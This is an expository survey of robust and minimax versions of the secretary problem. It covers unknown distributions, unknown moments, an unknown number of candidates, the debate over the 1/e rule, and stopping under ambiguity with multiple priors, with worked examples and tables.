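In the early 1940s Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein proved, in unpublished work, that under certain conditions the best invariant test of a statistical hypothesis is minimax. Jack Kiefer extended the theorem to sequential problems in 1957. In the proof, an arbitrary rule is applied to the offers after they have all undergone the same random shift and change of scale, chosen from a very wide range. The resulting rule is nearly invariant, because a further shift or change of scale hardly affects the distribution of the random one. Its chance of success in any one environment is an average of the original rule's chances over many environments, so it is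 at least as high as the original rule's worst case. Therefore no rule can guarantee a higher chance of success than the best invariant rule.

Samuels (1979), in *Minimax Stopping Rules When the Underlying Distribution Is Uniform*, finds minimax rules for offers that are uniform on an unknown interval. His proof uses the first two offers to fix a zero and a unit, so it covers only rules that never accept the first offer. He uses a separate argument for rules that accept the first offer for some range of values. For any such rule, there is a short interval in which it accepts practically all first offers. When the offers are uniform on that interval, the rule nearly always takes the first one and wins with probability close to 1/n.

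Samuels then finds the best invariant rule by a Bayesian calculation. He gives the endpoints α and β a prior density proportional to 1/(β − α). This prior is improper, but after two different offers the updated density is an ordinary probability density. The optimal rule under this updated density, called a formal Bayes rule, uses only the ranks, and Samuels concludes that the best rank-based rule is minimax for every n.

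### A Bayesian who expects a uniform distribution

Samuels was building on a Bayesian model that Theodor Stewart had published a year earlier. Stewart's searcher is also sure that the distribution is uniform, but she has a proper prior for its endpoints, with density

k(k + 1)(u − l)^k/(β − α)^(k + 2) for α below l and β above u.

She is certain that the distribution extends below l and above u, and the larger k is, the more she doubts that it extends much further. After j offers her density has the same form, with k replaced by k + j, and l and u replaced by the smallest and largest values among the original l and u and the j offers.

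Ferguson shows that if the searcher wins only by choosing the largest offer, and only if it exceeds u, her prior has the same effect as k + 1 earlier offers. After j of the n offers, a current maximum above u is the largest of all with probability (k + j + 1)/(k + n + 1), whatever values she has seen. This is the same probability as in a classical secretary problem with n + k + 1 applicants in which she has already rejected k + 1, the best of whom scored u. Her Bayes rule is a cutoff rule that starts accepting records k + 1 places earlier than the best rule for n + k + 1 applicants, or immediately if that would be before the first offer.

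With ten offers, for example, the classical rule passes over the first three. A searcher with k = 1 acts as if there were twelve offers and she had already seen two. The best rule for twelve passes over four, so she passes over the first two real offers and takes the next record above u. With k = 4 she acts as if she had already seen five of fifteen, and she accepts the first real offer if it exceeds u.

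How much an error in u lowers her probability of winning depends on k and on the direction of the error. If u is too low and all ten offers exceed it, the rule for k = 1 becomes an ordinary cutoff rule that passes over the first two offers, and it wins with probability 0.366 instead of 0.399. The rule for k = 4 takes the first offer and wins with probability 0.1. If u is too high and no offer reaches it, both rules take the last offer and win with probability 0.1.

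As the sequence gets longer, a fixed number of imaginary earlier offers matters less. For every k, the Bayes rule's chance of success approaches 1/e, the same limit as for the minimax rule. For a fixed n, the classical problem corresponds exactly to k = −1, but the formula is a probability density only if k is positive. This is why Ferguson needed a different prior for the game of googol.

### When near misses count

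The values become useful again if the searcher wants a high offer but not necessarily the best one. Stewart and Samuels also consider a loss equal to the share of the distribution above the accepted offer. (They describe a buyer looking for a low price, which is the same problem with high and low reversed.) The expected loss is 1/(n + 1) for a searcher who can see all n offers before taking the best, and about 2/n, when n is large, for one who knows the endpoints but has to decide on each offer as it comes.

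If she sees only ranks, her best rule minimises the expected rank of the offer she takes, because the expected share of the distribution above the i-th best of n offers is i/(n + 1). In 1964 Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels showed that the lowest achievable expected rank approaches 3.8695 as n grows, so the best rank-based rule has an expected loss of about 3.8695/n. Samuels proves that the minimax loss over all uniform distributions is lower, at about 3.478/n. Not knowing the endpoints accounts for about 79% of the gap between 2/n and 3.87/n, and using only ranks accounts for the other 21%.

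The minimax rule passes over about the first 29% of offers. It then accepts any offer close enough to the best so far, with the allowed gap set as a fraction of the range of values seen. With 100 offers, this fraction is about 2% after 50 offers and about 19% after 90. Values help here because they show whether the second-best offer so far is just below the best or far below it, which ranks do not. This gap doesn't matter when only the very best offer counts, because the second-best is then worthless.

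Under the changed payoff, the minimax rule therefore no longer agrees with the best rank-based rule. For n ≥ 6, however, it is still the formal Bayes rule under Samuels's improper prior.

Much of the minimax rule's advantage over rules that use only ranks comes from allowing for how little the early offers reveal. Samuels also tries a simpler rule that treats the range seen so far as the distribution's full range and sets its thresholds accordingly. Even with the best starting point, its expected loss is about 3.82/n, so it keeps only about an eighth of that advantage.

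For normal distributions, not knowing the parameters again reduces the expected payoff much less. Petruccelli (1985), in *Maximin Optimal Stopping for Normally Distributed Random Variables*, finds the rule with the highest guaranteed expected payoff when both the mean and variance are unknown. The payoff is the accepted offer's distance above the mean, in standard deviations. With 10 offers, the rule obtains 0.95, compared with 1.28 for someone who knows the mean and variance. The figures are 2.15 and 2.29 with 100 offers, and 3.03 and 3.07 with 1,000.

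### Knowing every moment

An employer may know summary figures, such as the average score in past years and the variance, instead of the distribution's family. These are examples of moments. The t-th moment is the expected value of the t-th power of an offer, so the mean is the first moment, and the variance follows from the first two. One might expect someone who knew enough moments to know practically everything about the distribution.

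Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, prove that knowing all the moments does not raise the guaranteed chance of picking the best offer. For every n, the most a searcher can guarantee is still the success probability of the best cutoff rule in the classical problem, even if she also knows that the offers are independent draws from a single distribution. They worked out this last case with help from an AI model, GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and have written all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

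The cutoff rule, with ties broken at random, achieves the guarantee. To prove that no rule does better, Cristi and colleagues need environments with the same moments in which the searcher's rule cannot make use of the values.

**Many distributions with the same moments.** The simplest case has two distributions. Multiply out the infinite product

(1 + x)(1 + x/10)(1 + x/100)…

to get a series w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, in which all the coefficients are positive. The product is zero at x = −1, −10, −100 and so on, because one of its factors is zero there. At these points the odd terms of the series are negative and the even terms positive, so they must cancel. At x = 1, 10, 100 and so on, the even terms therefore have the same sum as the odd terms. Now let one distribution consist of the offers 10^j with even j, each with probability proportional to w_j, and let the other consist of those with odd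 j. The t-th moment of each is proportional to the sum of its terms at x = 10^t, so all their moments are equal.

Both distributions have a mean of 11, a mean square of 1,111, and the same higher moments. The first produces an offer of 1 about 90% of the time and an offer of 100 nearly all the rest of the time, but never an offer of 10. The second produces an offer of 10 in 99.9% of cases, so 10 is nearly always the best offer available.

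Cristi and colleagues generalise this to any number N of distributions. They use longer factors, with complex roots of unity in place of −1, and replace 10 with a larger number B. If B is large enough, the first distribution is almost certain to produce the offer 1, the second B, the third B², and so on up to B^(N − 1) for the last. All N distributions still have identical moments.

**The Ramsey argument.** A rule can treat these N values in any way. It might accept one of them with probability 0.9 if it comes first, and the next larger one with probability 0.1. But if we round all acceptance probabilities down to whole percentages, there are only 101 possible probabilities for the first offer, so when N is large, many of the values must have the same one. Later decisions depend on several values and the order in which they arrived, and Ramsey's theorem extends the argument to such combinations.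 If N is large enough, there is a set of k values within which the rounded probabilities depend only on the position and relative ranks of the offers. As long as all the offers are different values from this set, the rule is practically a rank-based rule, so it can win only slightly more often than the best cutoff rule. Finer rounding makes the excess as small as we like.

In the environment that defeats the rule, each offer is an independent draw from the same equal mixture of the k distributions that belong to those k values. Every such mixture has the same moments, so the searcher cannot learn from the moments which k values she will face. Almost all the offers are values from the chosen set, and they are unlikely to repeat if k is large. With ten offers, the probability of a repeat is at most 45/k, which is 1% when k is 4,500.

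This environment depends on the rule, as in the older Ramsey proofs for googol. But for a given N and k the number of mixtures is finite, so by the minimax theorem there is a single prior over them against which every rule fails. A Bayesian who held that prior and knew every moment would lose almost nothing by using only the ranks.

Such beliefs would be stranger than those that justify the cutoff rule in googol. Ramsey's theorem can require an enormous N, and the offers would then range over N powers of an already large number. The result also depends on offers having no upper limit. If an employer scores applicants from 0 to 100, the full sequence of moments determines the distribution exactly, and she can then pick a best applicant with probability at least 0.580. The moments of a normal distribution also determine it exactly.

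Even with bounded scores, however, she would need many moments to be sure of the distribution. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the first 100 moments are always enough, but a lemma by Cristi and colleagues implies that two distributions can agree on the first 99 and have no scores in common. By contrast, someone who knows that the distribution is normal needs only the first two moments.

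## A secretary problem with an unknown number of candidates

The classical rule passes over about the first 37% of applicants, so an employer can use it only if she knows how many there will be. If she doesn't, she also runs a new risk that an applicant she rejects may turn out to be the last, in which case she has hired nobody and failed.

The environment here is the number of applicants, N. Given Hill and Krengel's (1992) extension of the googol result, the scores matter little. Whether the employer can observe time matters much more.

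### When the employer sees only the order of arrival

Suppose she knows that N is at most n and believes every number from 1 to n is equally likely. Presman and Sonin solved this problem in 1972. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (Bayón, Fortuny and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for large n, the Bayes rule passes over about n/e² applicants, or 13.5% of the maximum, and wins with probability about 2/e², or 0.271.

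To see where these numbers come from, consider the applicant at position i. He is the best of all with probability (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n), because N must be at least i and each of the N positions is then equally likely to hold the best. For i = tn this is close to (−ln t)/n. If the employer passes over the first xn applicants, she has not yet stopped when he arrives with probability x/t. Her chance of winning is therefore about

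∫ (x/t)(−ln t) dt = x(ln x)²/2,

where the integral runs from x to 1. It is greatest at x = 1/e². With n = 100 the Bayes rule passes over 13 applicants and wins with probability 0.278. The rule that passes over 37, which would be best if N were certain to be 100, wins with probability only 0.187.

Other priors can lead to rules with no single cutoff. In an example from Bayón and colleagues, N is 100 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 otherwise. The employer should accept a record at position 100 but reject one at position 101, because if a 101st applicant arrives, 899 more will follow.

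Without a prior, the employer has to randomise to get a useful guarantee. If she always rejects the first applicant, she fails when N = 1, and if she always accepts him, she wins with probability only 1/n when N = n. *Minimax-Optimal Stop Rules and Distributions in Secretary Problems* (Hill and Krengel, 1991) gives the best randomised rule for every upper bound n. Hill (2009) describes the rule for n = 5 in *Knowing When to Stop*. The employer hires the first applicant with probability 26/75. If she rejects him and the second applicant is a record, she hires the second with probability 26/49. From the third applicant on, she hires any record.

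| Chance of winning | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.457 |
| Pass over one | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Pass over two | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.237 |
| Minimax rule | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.347 | 0.361 |

The least favourable prior makes N equal to 1 with probability 13/75, 2 with probability 2/75 and 5 with probability 60/75. Against this prior, each of the three cutoff rules in the table wins with probability 26/75, and no rule does better. The minimax rule is a mixture of the three, so it is also a Bayes rule for this prior.

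For larger n the rule has the same form. Let k be the number of applicants that the classical rule for n would pass over, and let v be the guarantee. The employer accepts a record at position i, for i up to k, with probability

v/(1 − v(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(i − 1))),

and accepts every record after that. These probabilities keep her chance of winning at exactly v for every N up to k. With n = 100, the acceptance probability rises from 0.170 for the first applicant to 0.58 for a record at position 37. Hill and Krengel describe the guarantee as about one success in five, but the exact value is 0.170, which is closer to one in six. In the worst case, N is 100 with probability 0.457 and otherwise at most 37, with the smallest numbers the most likely.

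If the uniform prior is correct and n = 100, the minimax rule wins with probability 0.178, which is more than a third lower than the Bayes rule's 0.278. But the minimax rule protects against a small N, whereas the Bayes rule always fails if there are 13 applicants or fewer.

The guaranteed chance of success falls in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the upper limit on N. A rule that wins with probability at least v for every N up to n must stop at some point in a sequence of n candidates with probability at least v(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This probability cannot exceed 1, so v is at most 0.193 for n = 100. *Degree-Parameterized Analysis of Sampling-Based Online Matching* (2026) proves that no rule guarantees a positive chance of success when N has no upper limit.

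A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every N and better for some N. Abdel-Hamid, Bather and Trustrum (1982), in *The secretary problem with an unknown number of candidates*, showed that some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any proper prior, but that a single improper prior accounts for every admissible rule.

### What past searches reveal about N

An employer who has hired before may know more about N than an upper limit. Zhang and Jaillet (2023), in *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates*, study how much this helps when she still sees only the order of arrival. If she knows the distribution of N, the Bayes rule may be complicated, but some rule with a single cutoff always wins at least 1/e times as often. To find one, she chooses the position K that maximises the probability that at least K applicants come and the best of all who come is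 among the first K. No rule can win with a probability higher than this maximum, and the classical rule for K applicants wins with at least 1/e times that probability.

If she has only a record of how many applicants came in earlier searches, a few searches are usually enough to bring her chance of winning close to the optimum. Zhang and Jaillet tested a learning method on eight kinds of distribution for the number of applicants, N, with upper limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. On average, the method's chance of winning was 0.076 below the optimum after one past search, 0.012 below after ten and 0.003 below after fifty. Using only the average of the past numbers can be much worse. When N was equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000, the classical rule for the average number was still 0.121 below the optimum after 500 searches, because it suited neither number.

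Both the minimax rule and the learning method need N to be independent of the employer's decisions. Zhang and Jaillet show that if an opponent can watch her decisions and choose when to end the sequence, no rule can guarantee her a probability of winning above 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100.

### When the employer can see a clock

Now suppose that each applicant arrives at a random time, independently of the others, and that the employer knows the distribution of arrival times but nothing about N. She can measure time by the expected share of applicants who have arrived, so that arrival times are uniform between 0 and 1. In *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems*, Bruss (1984) proposed that she wait until time 1/e and take the first record after that.

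This rule wins with probability at least 1/e for every N. Suppose the best applicant arrives at a time t later than 1/e. The employer hires him if nobody came before him, or if the best of those who did came before time 1/e. Given that somebody came earlier, the second condition holds with probability (1/e)/t. Her chance of hiring him is therefore at least (1/e)/t, and integrating this over t from 1/e to 1 gives 1/e. The possibility that nobody came earlier raises her probability of winning above 1/e, by an amount that shrinks as N grows. She wins with probability 0.632 if N = 1, 0.432 if N = 2 and 0.372 if N = 5. No rule can guarantee more than 1/e, because even the best rule for a known N has a probability of winning that tends to 1/e as N grows.

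A clock can help the employer more than a correct prior. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, the 1/e rule wins with probability 0.372, while the Bayes rule for an employer who knows this prior but has no clock wins with probability 0.278. However, the 1/e rule hires no one if the best applicant arrives before time 1/e, which happens with probability 1/e.

Bruss and Samuels (1987) extended the result to other payoffs in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Optimal Selection Problems*. They showed that, for any loss that depends on the rank of the person hired, the best rule for infinitely many applicants is minimax over all distributions of N. Samuels later explained why the guarantee carries over to a finite N. He supposed that there are infinitely many applicants and the employer sees only the N best. Hiding the others changes her choice only when she would have hired one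 of them, and this cannot hurt her as long as hiring nobody is no worse than hiring the applicant ranked N + 1. For example, she can keep the expected rank of her hire below 3.87 for every N. If she has no clock and N is uniform between 1 and n, the lowest achievable expected rank grows without limit as n increases.

Bruss and Samuels also showed that these rules are Bayes against an improper prior that is meant to express ignorance of N. For the 1/e rule, a flat prior that gives every whole number the same weight is enough. If k applicants have arrived by time t, the updated probability of each N is

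C(N, k) × t^(k + 1) × (1 − t)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k applicants from N. A record that arrives at time t is the best of all with probability k/N, and averaging this over N gives exactly t, whatever k is. If the employer rejects him and waits for the next record, she wins with probability −t ln t. The two are equal at t = 1/e, so she should start accepting records then, however many applicants she has seen. The flat prior is improper for the same reason as the limiting prior in googol.

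### The dispute over whether the 1/e rule is optimal

Bruss asked in 1983 whether the 1/e rule is optimal for someone with no information about N. In *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information*, Bruss (2020) rejects the argument that it is optimal because it appears so under a flat prior on N. A flat prior makes N likely to be very large, so it does not represent having no information.

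Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, modelled ignorance differently and concluded that the 1/e rule is not optimal. They assumed that if k applicants have arrived by time t, more should be expected at a rate of k/t. Suppose the first applicant arrives just before time 1/e. Under this assumption, hiring him wins with probability 0.582, and rejecting him to follow the 1/e rule wins with probability 0.291. Under the flat prior, both probabilities are 0.368.

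The difference arises because the flat prior implies a rate of (k + 1)/t. After one arrival at time 1/e, the employer expects 3.4 more applicants under this prior, compared with 1.7 under Bruss and Rogers's assumption. A Bayesian would get their rate from another improper prior, with weights proportional to 1/N. The two priors lead to nearly the same decisions once many applicants have arrived, but to different decisions about the first few, and complete ignorance of N does not favour either prior.

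Gnedin (2021), in *How to beat the 1/e-strategy of best choice*, compares rules at each value of N, which avoids having to define ignorance. For any fixed N, the best time to start accepting records is earlier than 1/e. It is 0 for one or two applicants and 0.268 for three, and it approaches 1/e as N grows. Against any proper prior, starting slightly earlier than 1/e therefore wins more often, so the 1/e rule, although minimax, is not Bayes for any proper prior. No distribution of N is least favourable, because an opponent can push the chance of winning towards 1/e only by making N ever larger.

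A searcher with a proper prior may win almost as often with the 1/e rule as with the Bayes rule. If N has a geometric distribution with a mean of 20, the Bayes rule starts accepting at time 0.335 and wins with probability 0.387, compared with 0.386 for the 1/e rule. With a mean of 5, the winning probabilities are 0.460 and 0.435, respectively.

Gnedin also shows that the 1/e rule is not the only minimax rule, contrary to common belief. One alternative is identical except that it accepts the first applicant only if he arrives after time 1 − 1/e (about 0.632).

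| Chance of winning | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/e rule | 0.632 | 0.432 | 0.390 | 0.372 | 0.368 |
| Gnedin's alternative | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.392 | 0.370 |

The alternative does better for every N above 2 because, if the first applicant comes late, all his competitors are still to come. It does worse only when he has no competitors. Bruss and Rogers's correction goes in the opposite direction. It accepts some first applicants earlier than the 1/e rule does, because under their assumption a first applicant who arrives around time 1/e is fairly likely to be the only one.

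Gnedin shows that if the employer knows an upper limit on N, however high, some rule beats the 1/e rule for every N up to that limit. His paper left open whether, without a limit, any rule does at least as well as the 1/e rule for every N and better for some. The difficulty is the case of a single applicant. An employer who is sure that at least two will come can use an alternative rule that does at least as well as the 1/e rule, whatever N is.

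## A secretary problem with an ambiguous chance of seeing a better candidate

The secretary problems so far assume that applicants arrive in random order, so applicant j is a record (the best so far) with probability 1/j, whatever happened before. The employer wins if she stops at the last record. She may doubt that the order is random, however. If strong applicants tend to apply early, for instance, later ones will rarely be records. *The Best Choice Problem under Ambiguity* (Chudjakow and Riedel, 2009) replaces 1/j with an interval. The employer knows only that the chance of a record at position j lies between a(j) and b(j), and she wants the rule with the highest guaranteed probability of winning.

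The first applicant is always a record. Each later applicant's chance of being a record can be anywhere in its interval and can depend on which earlier applicants were records. The intervals do not change with experience, so an employer who has seen hardly any records still worries just as much about seeing many later.

### Beliefs that let a searcher keep to her plan

A person who ranks plans by their lowest expected payoff across several priors may abandon a good plan halfway, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, gives an example with two steps, each of which goes up or down. The searcher can take 2.50 before the first step. After the first step, she can take 3 if it went up or 1 if it went down. After the second, she gets 6 if the two steps went in different directions and nothing otherwise. Under one of her two priors, the probability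 of going up is 1/3 at both steps, and under the other it is 2/3 at both.

Waiting until the end yields 6 with probability 4/9 under either prior, an expected value of 2.67, so she decides to wait. But if the first step goes up, her worst case is the second prior, under which the next step goes down with probability only 1/3. Waiting is then worth 2, so she takes the 3 instead. After a step down she would still wait. The plan she would actually follow is worth only 2.33 under the first prior, so if she foresees her change of mind, she takes the 2.50 at once.

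Her difficulty is that each prior in her set is bad after one of the two first steps and good after the other, so the set lacks a prior that is bad after both. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set of priors rectangular if it has no such gaps, meaning that whenever it contains two priors, it also contains any prior that follows the first up to some point and the second from there on. The switching point may depend on what has happened. They prove that someone who maximises her lowest expected payoff after every history is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates each prior in it by Bayes's formula. Dynamic consistency means that if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever she learns next, it is at least as good now.

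Any set of priors can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations. In Riedel's example, waiting until the end is then worth 2 from the start, and the searcher takes the 2.50 without changing her mind. But the additions can contradict what she knows. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions, and she will first hear whether the ball drawn is green. The probability of red is 1/3 under every prior she started with, but it ranges from 1/9 to 1 in the smallest rectangular set that contains them.

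With a rectangular set of priors, a searcher can work backwards from the last offer as in an ordinary stopping problem. At each point, the value of the search is the larger of the payoff from stopping and the lowest expected value of continuing. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, shows that the resulting rule is also optimal for a Bayesian with a particular prior from the set. This prior combines the worst probabilities for the next step after each history, and rectangularity ensures that it belongs to the set. It depends on the payoffs, so an ambiguity-averse searcher can behave like a Bayesian whose prior changes from one problem to the next.

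Chudjakow and Riedel's set is rectangular because the chance of a record can vary freely within its interval. But Riedel's theorem does not apply directly, because it requires the payoff to be known when the employer stops, and an employer who accepts a record does not yet know whether a better candidate will follow.

### Two opposite fears

Once the employer has accepted applicant j, only a later record can make her lose, so her worst case is that records are as likely as possible. Her guaranteed chance of having hired the best is then

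B(j) = (1 − b(j + 1)) × (1 − b(j + 2)) × … × (1 − b(n)).

Chudjakow and Riedel treat this number as the payoff from accepting a record at j. They prove, again using rectangularity, that this substitution leaves the guarantee of every stopping rule unchanged. The new payoff is known at the moment of stopping, so the theorem now applies.

Before she has accepted anyone, the employer needs a record to appear, and her worst case is that records are as unlikely as possible. Let V(j) be her guaranteed chance of winning when applicant j is about to arrive. If she is prepared to accept a record at j, then

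V(j) = a(j) × B(j) + (1 − a(j)) × V(j + 1),

starting from V(n) = a(n). If she is not, V(j) equals V(j + 1). She accepts a record when B(j) is at least V(j + 1). As in the classical problem, the value of accepting rises with j and the value of continuing cannot, so the best rule is still a cutoff rule.

To find the cutoff, let w(j) be V(j + 1) divided by B(j), with V calculated as if she accepted every record from j + 1 on. Dividing the recursion by B gives

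w(j) = (a(j + 1) + (1 − a(j + 1)) × w(j + 1)) / (1 − b(j + 1)), with w(n) = 0.

She starts accepting records at the first position where w(j) is at most 1. If both bounds equal 1/j, then w(j) is 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1), and the condition is the same as in the classical problem.

If there are four applicants and the chance of a record at position j lies between 0.6/j and 1.67/j, then w(3) is 0.26, w(2) is 0.91 and w(1) is well above 1. The employer therefore passes over the first applicant and takes the next record, as she would in random order. Her guaranteed chance of winning is 0.243, compared with 0.458 in random order.

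### The Bayesian who would follow the same rule

The rule is optimal for a Bayesian who believes that records occur with the low probabilities a(j), but only if the payoff from accepting is B(j), which is calculated on the pessimistic assumption that many records will follow. A Bayesian with the same belief who only wanted to hire the best applicant could act differently.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two applicants and that the second is better than the first with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Accepting the first guarantees a success probability of at least 0.2, and waiting guarantees at least 0.3, so Chudjakow and Riedel's employer waits. A Bayesian who put the probability that the second is better at 0.3 would accept the first and have a 0.7 probability of success. Waiting is a Bayes rule for the original payoff only if the probability that the second is better is at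 least 0.5.

As Chudjakow (2010) points out in *On Knightian Uncertainty Models*, the worst case depends on the course of the search because accepting an applicant does not end the ambiguity. No single belief about the second applicant is the worst for both decisions. If the employer may toss a coin, she can guarantee 0.5, and the minimax argument for equaliser rules applies as usual, with a least favourable probability of one half. Chudjakow and Riedel consider only rules without randomisation, which lowers the guarantee in this example from 0.5 to 0.3.

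### How far the cutoff moves

The main example in their paper lets the chance of a record at position j lie between γ/j and 1/(γj), where γ is at most 1 and a smaller γ means more ambiguity. In a long sequence, let x be the share of applicants who have already arrived. The recursion for w then becomes a differential equation,

dw/dx = −(γ + (1/γ − γ) × w)/x, with w = 0 at x = 1,

whose solution is w = (γ²/(1 − γ²)) × (x^(−(1 − γ²)/γ) − 1). Setting this equal to 1 gives the share of applicants the employer passes over,

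x = γ^(2γ/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.6 the share is 0.384, and in Chudjakow and Riedel's table she accepts records from position 385 of 1,000 onward. As γ approaches 1, the logarithm of the share approaches −1, so the share approaches 1/e.

The cutoff hardly moves until the ambiguity is very large. The guaranteed chance of success, which approaches γ^(2/(1 − γ²)), falls much faster.

| γ | Share passed over, long sequence | First position accepted out of 1,000 | Guaranteed success | Guarantee of the 1/e cutoff | Success if the order is random |
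|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 369 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 369 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 0.384 | 385 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.368 |
| 0.3 | 0.452 | 453 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.359 |
| 0.1 | 0.628 | 630 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.292 |

With γ = 0.6, the chance that the 100th candidate is the best so far could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.7%. But an employer who ignores this ambiguity and passes over the usual first 37% of candidates lowers her guarantee by only about 0.0005. If she uses the robust cutoff and the order turns out to be random, she loses even less. The choice between the two rules starts to matter at around γ = 0.3, where the upper bound on the chance is eleven times the lower bound and neither rule can guarantee much.

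### Whether ambiguity brings stopping forward

Chudjakow and Riedel draw from their table the testable prediction that people who are more uncertain wait longer before they accept anyone. Whether this holds depends on how one widens the interval. If the chance of a record lies between s/j and t/j, the same calculation gives (s/t)^(1/(t − s)) as the share of candidates the employer passes over before accepting a record. With s = 0.5 and t = 1.5 this share is one third, which is below the classical 1/e (about 0.368), so the employer starts accepting records earlier than in the classical problem.

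Comparing the ambiguity-averse employer with a Bayesian who chooses the same cutoff shows why. A Bayesian who is sure that the chance is c/j passes over a share e^(−1/c) of the candidates in a long sequence, so she waits longer if she expects more records (a larger c). She wins with probability close to 1/e whatever c is. The ambiguity-averse employer has the same cutoff as a Bayesian with c = (t − s)/ln(t/s), the logarithmic mean of s and t, which lies between their geometric and arithmetic means. In the published example, the classical value of 1 is the geometric mean of the bounds, so c is above 1 (about 1.04 at γ = 0.6) and the employer waits longer than in the classical problem. In the second example, 1 is the arithmetic mean, so c is below 1 (about 0.91) and she waits less.

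A game with coin tosses shows the same thing more simply. The player watches a fixed number of tosses and wins if she stops at the last head. Each toss comes up heads with a probability between a and b, and this probability may vary from toss to toss. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, draw the underlying distinction between experiments that are identical and experiments that a person merely cannot tell apart. With m tosses still to come, the player should accept a head if

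((1 − a)/(1 − b))^m ≤ b/a.

If she knows that the probability of heads is 0.1, she ignores any heads before the last ten tosses. If she knows only that it lies between 0.02 and 0.18, she starts accepting heads earlier, from the last thirteen tosses, because the danger that heads are rare matters more than the danger that another will follow. If it lies between 0.025 and 0.4, a factor of four either side of 0.1, she waits for the last six, because the danger that another head will follow matters more.

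If the coin's probability is above one half, a player who knows it waits until the last toss, so ambiguity cannot make the player stop later. This contradicts Chudjakow and Riedel's further claim that ambiguity delays stopping when the interval is centred on a probability above one half.

The number of offers passed over can also stay fixed however long the sequence is. For example, if the chance of a record is known to halve with each applicant, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, the employer should pass over the first applicant and take the next record. Chudjakow and Riedel show that the cutoff also stops growing under ambiguity if both bounds on that chance fall fast enough.

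When the payoff is known at the moment of acceptance, the second fear disappears. Riedel's example is a driver who wants to park as close as possible to her destination and does not know how many spaces are free. She should act as if the probability that a space is free were the lowest she considers possible. If that probability is one in a hundred, she starts looking 68 places before her destination, while a driver who knew that one space in twenty was free would start 13 places before it. For the same reason, a job seeker who faces a set of possible wage distributions sets a lower reservation wage.

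### When the employer sees the values

Obradović (2018), in *Robust Maximum Detection*, extends the model to a searcher who sees the value of each offer. She starts by assuming that offers are uniform between 0 and 1 but allows for error. In one version, the true density of each offer can be anything between 1/λ and λ times the uniform density, and it can change from one offer to the next. The best rule has the same form as when the distribution is known. It accepts a record if the record exceeds a threshold that falls as the end approaches.

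After accepting an offer, the searcher fears high values. Before accepting one, she may fear a middling value more than a low one. Suppose that two offers remain and the best so far is poor. The worst next offer is then a middling record, which is hardly worth accepting but makes it harder for the last offer to be a record. Her worst-case belief therefore depends on the best value so far, and the offers are not independent under that belief. For this reason, Obradović finds the thresholds first and then the worst-case belief.

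For λ = 2, the recursion gives a threshold of 0.5 with one offer left, the same as without ambiguity. At that value, accepting and waiting both guarantee a success probability of 0.25. With two offers left, the threshold is 0.732, compared with 0.690 when the distribution is known, so ambiguity makes the searcher slightly more selective.

The working paper's tables show much larger effects, with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.818, but these figures do not follow from the paper's theorem. The calculation uses the distribution with the highest offers for the last draw, even when the searcher has continued and needs that draw to be high. Her worst case is then the distribution with the lowest offers.

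Whether ambiguity delays stopping here again depends on the set of possible distributions, although Obradović also conjectures that it always does. In the paper's other example, the density is proportional to e^(ax), with a between given bounds, and a = 0 is the uniform case. If a can be anything from −3 to 1, offers may be much worse than uniform but only a little better, and ambiguity leads to earlier stopping with one offer left because the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.39.

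This searcher cannot rely on the cutoff rule's usual guarantee. The guarantee holds when a searcher knows only the moments of the distribution, as Cristi and colleagues proved, because the offers still come in random order. If the distribution can shift during the search, the order of the offers may carry information that puts her at a disadvantage.

### When the set of priors is not rectangular

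An employer might find it far-fetched that the chance of a record changes from one applicant to the next in whatever way suits her least. Suppose she is sure that it is c/j with the same c throughout but knows only that c lies between 0.6 and 1.67. This set of priors is not rectangular. In a long sequence, passing over a share x and taking the next record wins with probability

c × ln(1/x) × x^c.

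This probability is lowest at one of the two bounds on c. The best cutoff makes the probabilities at the two bounds equal. It is a share of 0.384, the same as in Chudjakow and Riedel's model, but the guaranteed probability is 0.323 instead of 0.203.

But if she reconsiders, she will not keep to this plan. Suppose a record arrives just after she has seen 38.4% of the applicants. If she accepts it, her worst case is c = 1.67, and she is guaranteed only 0.203. If she passes it over and takes the next record, she is guaranteed 0.323, so she passes it over. If she foresees that she will keep reasoning this way, she starts accepting records only after 47.3% of the applicants, and her guarantee at the outset falls to 0.287.

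The employer with the rectangular set starts at 38.4% and does not change her plan later. If c is constant, she wins with probability at least 0.323, although she believes she can count on only 0.203. Her exaggerated pessimism thus leads to a better result than reconsidering a more realistic set of priors at each record.

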